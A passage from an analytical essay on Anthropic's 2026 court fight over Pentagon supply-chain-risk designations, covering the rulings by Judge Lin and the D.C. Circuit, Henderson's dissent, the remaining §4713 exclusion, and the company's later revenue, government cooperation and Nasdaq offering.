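Hegseth had used two statutes against Anthropic, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts. The American law firm Jones Walker explains that the company could challenge the § 3252 designation in an ordinary civil lawsuit, together with Trump's order and Hegseth's post. That case went to Judge Rita Lin in California. A company excluded under § 4713 has to petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and no other court may review the exclusion. Lin therefore could not lift the § 4713 designation.

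The two laws also define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. An American company that openly restricts what its software will do is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system, but it does fall under "any person", and its restrictions might count as manipulating the product.

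### Lin's injunction of 26 March

Anthropic waited 17 days for its first ruling, a preliminary injunction from Lin. It stopped the government from enforcing Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. This restored the situation as it was on 27 February, before the measures began. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers if it followed the normal rules.

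The administration then withdrew the labels and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Anthropic evidently still had influential supporters in Washington. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the injunction "a victory for national security" in his office's *Warner Welcomes Court Pausing Hegseth’s Designation of Anthropic* (2026).

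The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction, and the two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. This lack of urgency may suggest that officials did not believe Anthropic might sabotage military systems, but the second designation was still in force, so the Pentagon could already keep Claude out of its systems.

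### The judgment of 27 August

In a 59-page final judgment, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and the misuse of § 3252.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had also argued in public about how the state should use AI. She relied largely on the officials' words to assess motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had complained in his risk assessment that it had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon.

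The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic's restrictions had applied for two years, during which the company received security clearances and praise, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Government lawyers had also said they feared tampering regardless of what the contract allowed, so Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures just by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February.

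The timing alone is weaker evidence than she suggests, since the talks were failing in the same weeks that press coverage grew. The risk assessment is stronger evidence, because Michael cited the company's publicity as a reason the risk had increased when he could have justified the exclusion by the two restrictions alone.

American courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin thought this looser standard did not apply because the government had used its power as a sovereign. A customer can stop buying from a company, but it cannot normally order thousands of other businesses to do the same. Lin also thought Anthropic would have won even under the looser standard.

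Lin also found that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting and had shown no urgency that would excuse its failure to do so. Urgency would have been hard to show, because Michael was still sending Amodei contract language on 4 March.

Third, she found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in § 3252, and that the statute gave no basis for Hegseth's ban on dealing with the company, which she called a "secondary boycott". The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors. Its files contained nothing about the less intrusive measures that Hegseth was supposed to have ruled out, and no explanation of why the Pentagon's own testing would fail to catch a manipulated model. Pentagon staff and outside cloud companies test every new version of Claude before the military can use it, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests.

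Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. She also repeated that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, so even a complete victory would not have restored the $200 million agreement.

The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in the other case, criticised the judgment. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he said a company could not expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a reasonable objection to Anthropic's contract terms but a less reasonable one to the judgment, because the judgment left the Pentagon free to reject those terms.

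### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The judges in Washington were less sympathetic. On 8 April they refused to suspend the § 4713 determination while they considered it. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. At the hearing on 19 May, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by Trump, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

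Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June and that Anthropic filed a second petition as a precaution. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit combined the two petitions and rejected both by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

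Much of the ruling depended on the word "manipulate", which Katsas took in the neutral sense of "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". He read "deny" as declining to allow something, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, and the refusal denies the user a function. Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

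Katsas found enough evidence of such a risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and the dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Lin had examined the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the question about the operation and had seen no sign of sabotage in either, but the absence of malice made no difference to Katsas.

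Anthropic repeated that it has no remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". This is his best argument, but it applies equally to OpenAI and Google, whose models also refuse some requests.

On alternatives, the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. It also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's objections and rejected them in June, so the judges saw no sign that an earlier hearing would have helped. Few companies could win such a claim by that standard, because officials seldom reverse a decision they have already announced.

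The two courts contradicted each other most directly on free speech. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's campaign for AI safety, but he held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting regulation. The courts differed partly because Lin was also judging the posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology, while Katsas was reviewing only the formal exclusion. But Lin had also found the formal designation under § 3252 retaliatory, based on the same memorandum by Michael.

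### Henderson's dissent

Henderson argued that "manipulate" must mean an intentionally subversive act carried out by deception, because it appears in the statute beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress had meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She also pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

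The majority can fairly point out that Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, which suggests that it wanted the later law to reach further. But covering more people does not necessarily mean covering more kinds of acts. Henderson's reading still gives "any person" a substantial effect, because it includes saboteurs such as an American employee who secretly installs spying software.

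Kevin Frazier took a similar view in the online journal Lawfare. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), he criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign espionage into a way to pressure contractors. Its members sell to the government and have an obvious interest in a narrow definition, but their worry is realistic because almost every software company decides how its product operates and forbids some uses.

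### What remained of the exclusion

The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252. It held only that they did not control the broader 2018 law. Both rulings could therefore stand, and together they left Anthropic with a much smaller exclusion than the one Mieves had read about in March.

| Measure | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Blocked by Lin |
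| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic | Set aside by Lin |
| Designation under § 3252 | Set aside by Lin |
| Determination under § 4713 | In force; upheld by the D.C. Circuit |

The Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own information systems and from its contractors' work for it. Its 180-day period for removing the model had ended at the beginning of September. Civilian agencies could buy Claude again but could not be forced to. Military contractors could use it in their other business.

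Some of those contractors may stop using Claude altogether. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised them to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that makes both fighter jets and airliners may find it simpler to use another AI supplier for everything than to prove that it never used Claude in its military work. The surviving measure can therefore drive away some customers Anthropic is legally free to serve.

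Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's judgment (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice required by Congress, and that the majority's ruling conflicted with Lin's and with earlier Supreme Court decisions.

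Full courts rarely grant such requests. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one would probably succeed, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent and the disagreement with Lin both make the petition stronger than most. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December. Even if the court agreed to a rehearing, the exclusion would remain in force unless the judges suspended it, which the panel refused to do in April, or eventually ruled against the Pentagon.

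The litigation also gave Anthropic a reason to remain American that hardly anyone in Europe had mentioned. An American court had stopped the most dangerous measures against the company within a month of Trump's order, but a foreign company might have had less protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and Lin observed that most of the foreign adversaries Congress had in mind when it wrote § 3252 lack due process rights. If Anthropic had moved its legal seat to Munich, its American subsidiary could still have sued, but the German parent might not have been able to make the free speech claim that succeeded in California.

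### Cooperation with the government

Officials began working with Anthropic again while its lawyers were fighting the Pentagon. The company briefed several agencies on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, before releasing it outside the company. It later gave government partners access and helped national security agencies secure critical software for free. According to press reports in Lin's file, by mid-April the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it.

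The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports were right, part of the department was using an Anthropic model within weeks of Hegseth declaring the company a danger to national security. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. The most likely explanation is that the agencies wanted Mythos badly enough to ignore the dispute.

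The June export order interrupted this improvement, and Anthropic afterward promised the government earlier access to new models and more help with testing. After Lin ruled in its favor in August, the company said it remained "focused on working productively with the government" on national security, Axios reported. Its tone was just as mild after its defeat in September, when it said it "respectfully" disagreed.

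On 29 September, four days after that defeat, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic and five other companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

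The White House now treats Anthropic as one of the country's leading AI companies, under the same timetable as its competitors, while the Pentagon continues to exclude it. Anthropic has always presented itself as careful about safety, so these commitments require little of it. They also don't prove that the administration has forgiven the company, because every developer had good reason to maintain relations with it after the June order.

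### Feared losses and actual revenue

In March, Anthropic warned Lin that it might lose "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. The company took in $33.1 billion in the first nine months of the year, compared with the about $10.5 billion it would have taken in at February's pace.

The warning may not have been exaggerated. Lin suspended most of the measures less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. Without the injunction, cautious companies, including Anthropic's cloud suppliers, might have obeyed Hegseth's ban for months.

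Anthropic probably did lose some sales. In September it was still arguing that the designation had cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That claim is compatible with the revenue figures, since a loss of $2 billion would be about 6 percent of Anthropic's revenue over nine months, and growth from other customers could easily have hidden it. Outsiders cannot measure the lost business, but the figures show that the exclusion never threatened the company's survival.

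### The share offering on Nasdaq

Anthropic filed for its Nasdaq offering on 26 October, a month after losing in the D.C. Circuit. In November, the company and a few existing shareholders sold about $94 billion worth of shares to investors who knew that the Pentagon's exclusion was in force and might last for years.

At the closing price on 30 November, Anthropic was worth about $1.9 trillion, five times its $380 billion valuation in February. The two figures are roughly comparable because valuations in private funding rounds usually also count shares that a company has promised but not yet issued.

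By December, Anthropic had public shareholders, many of them American, which it did not have when Mieves wrote his letter. If a European government had tried to move the company's headquarters then, Anthropic's directors would have had to explain to these shareholders, in filings with the American securities regulator, why the company should move abroad so soon after selling them its shares.
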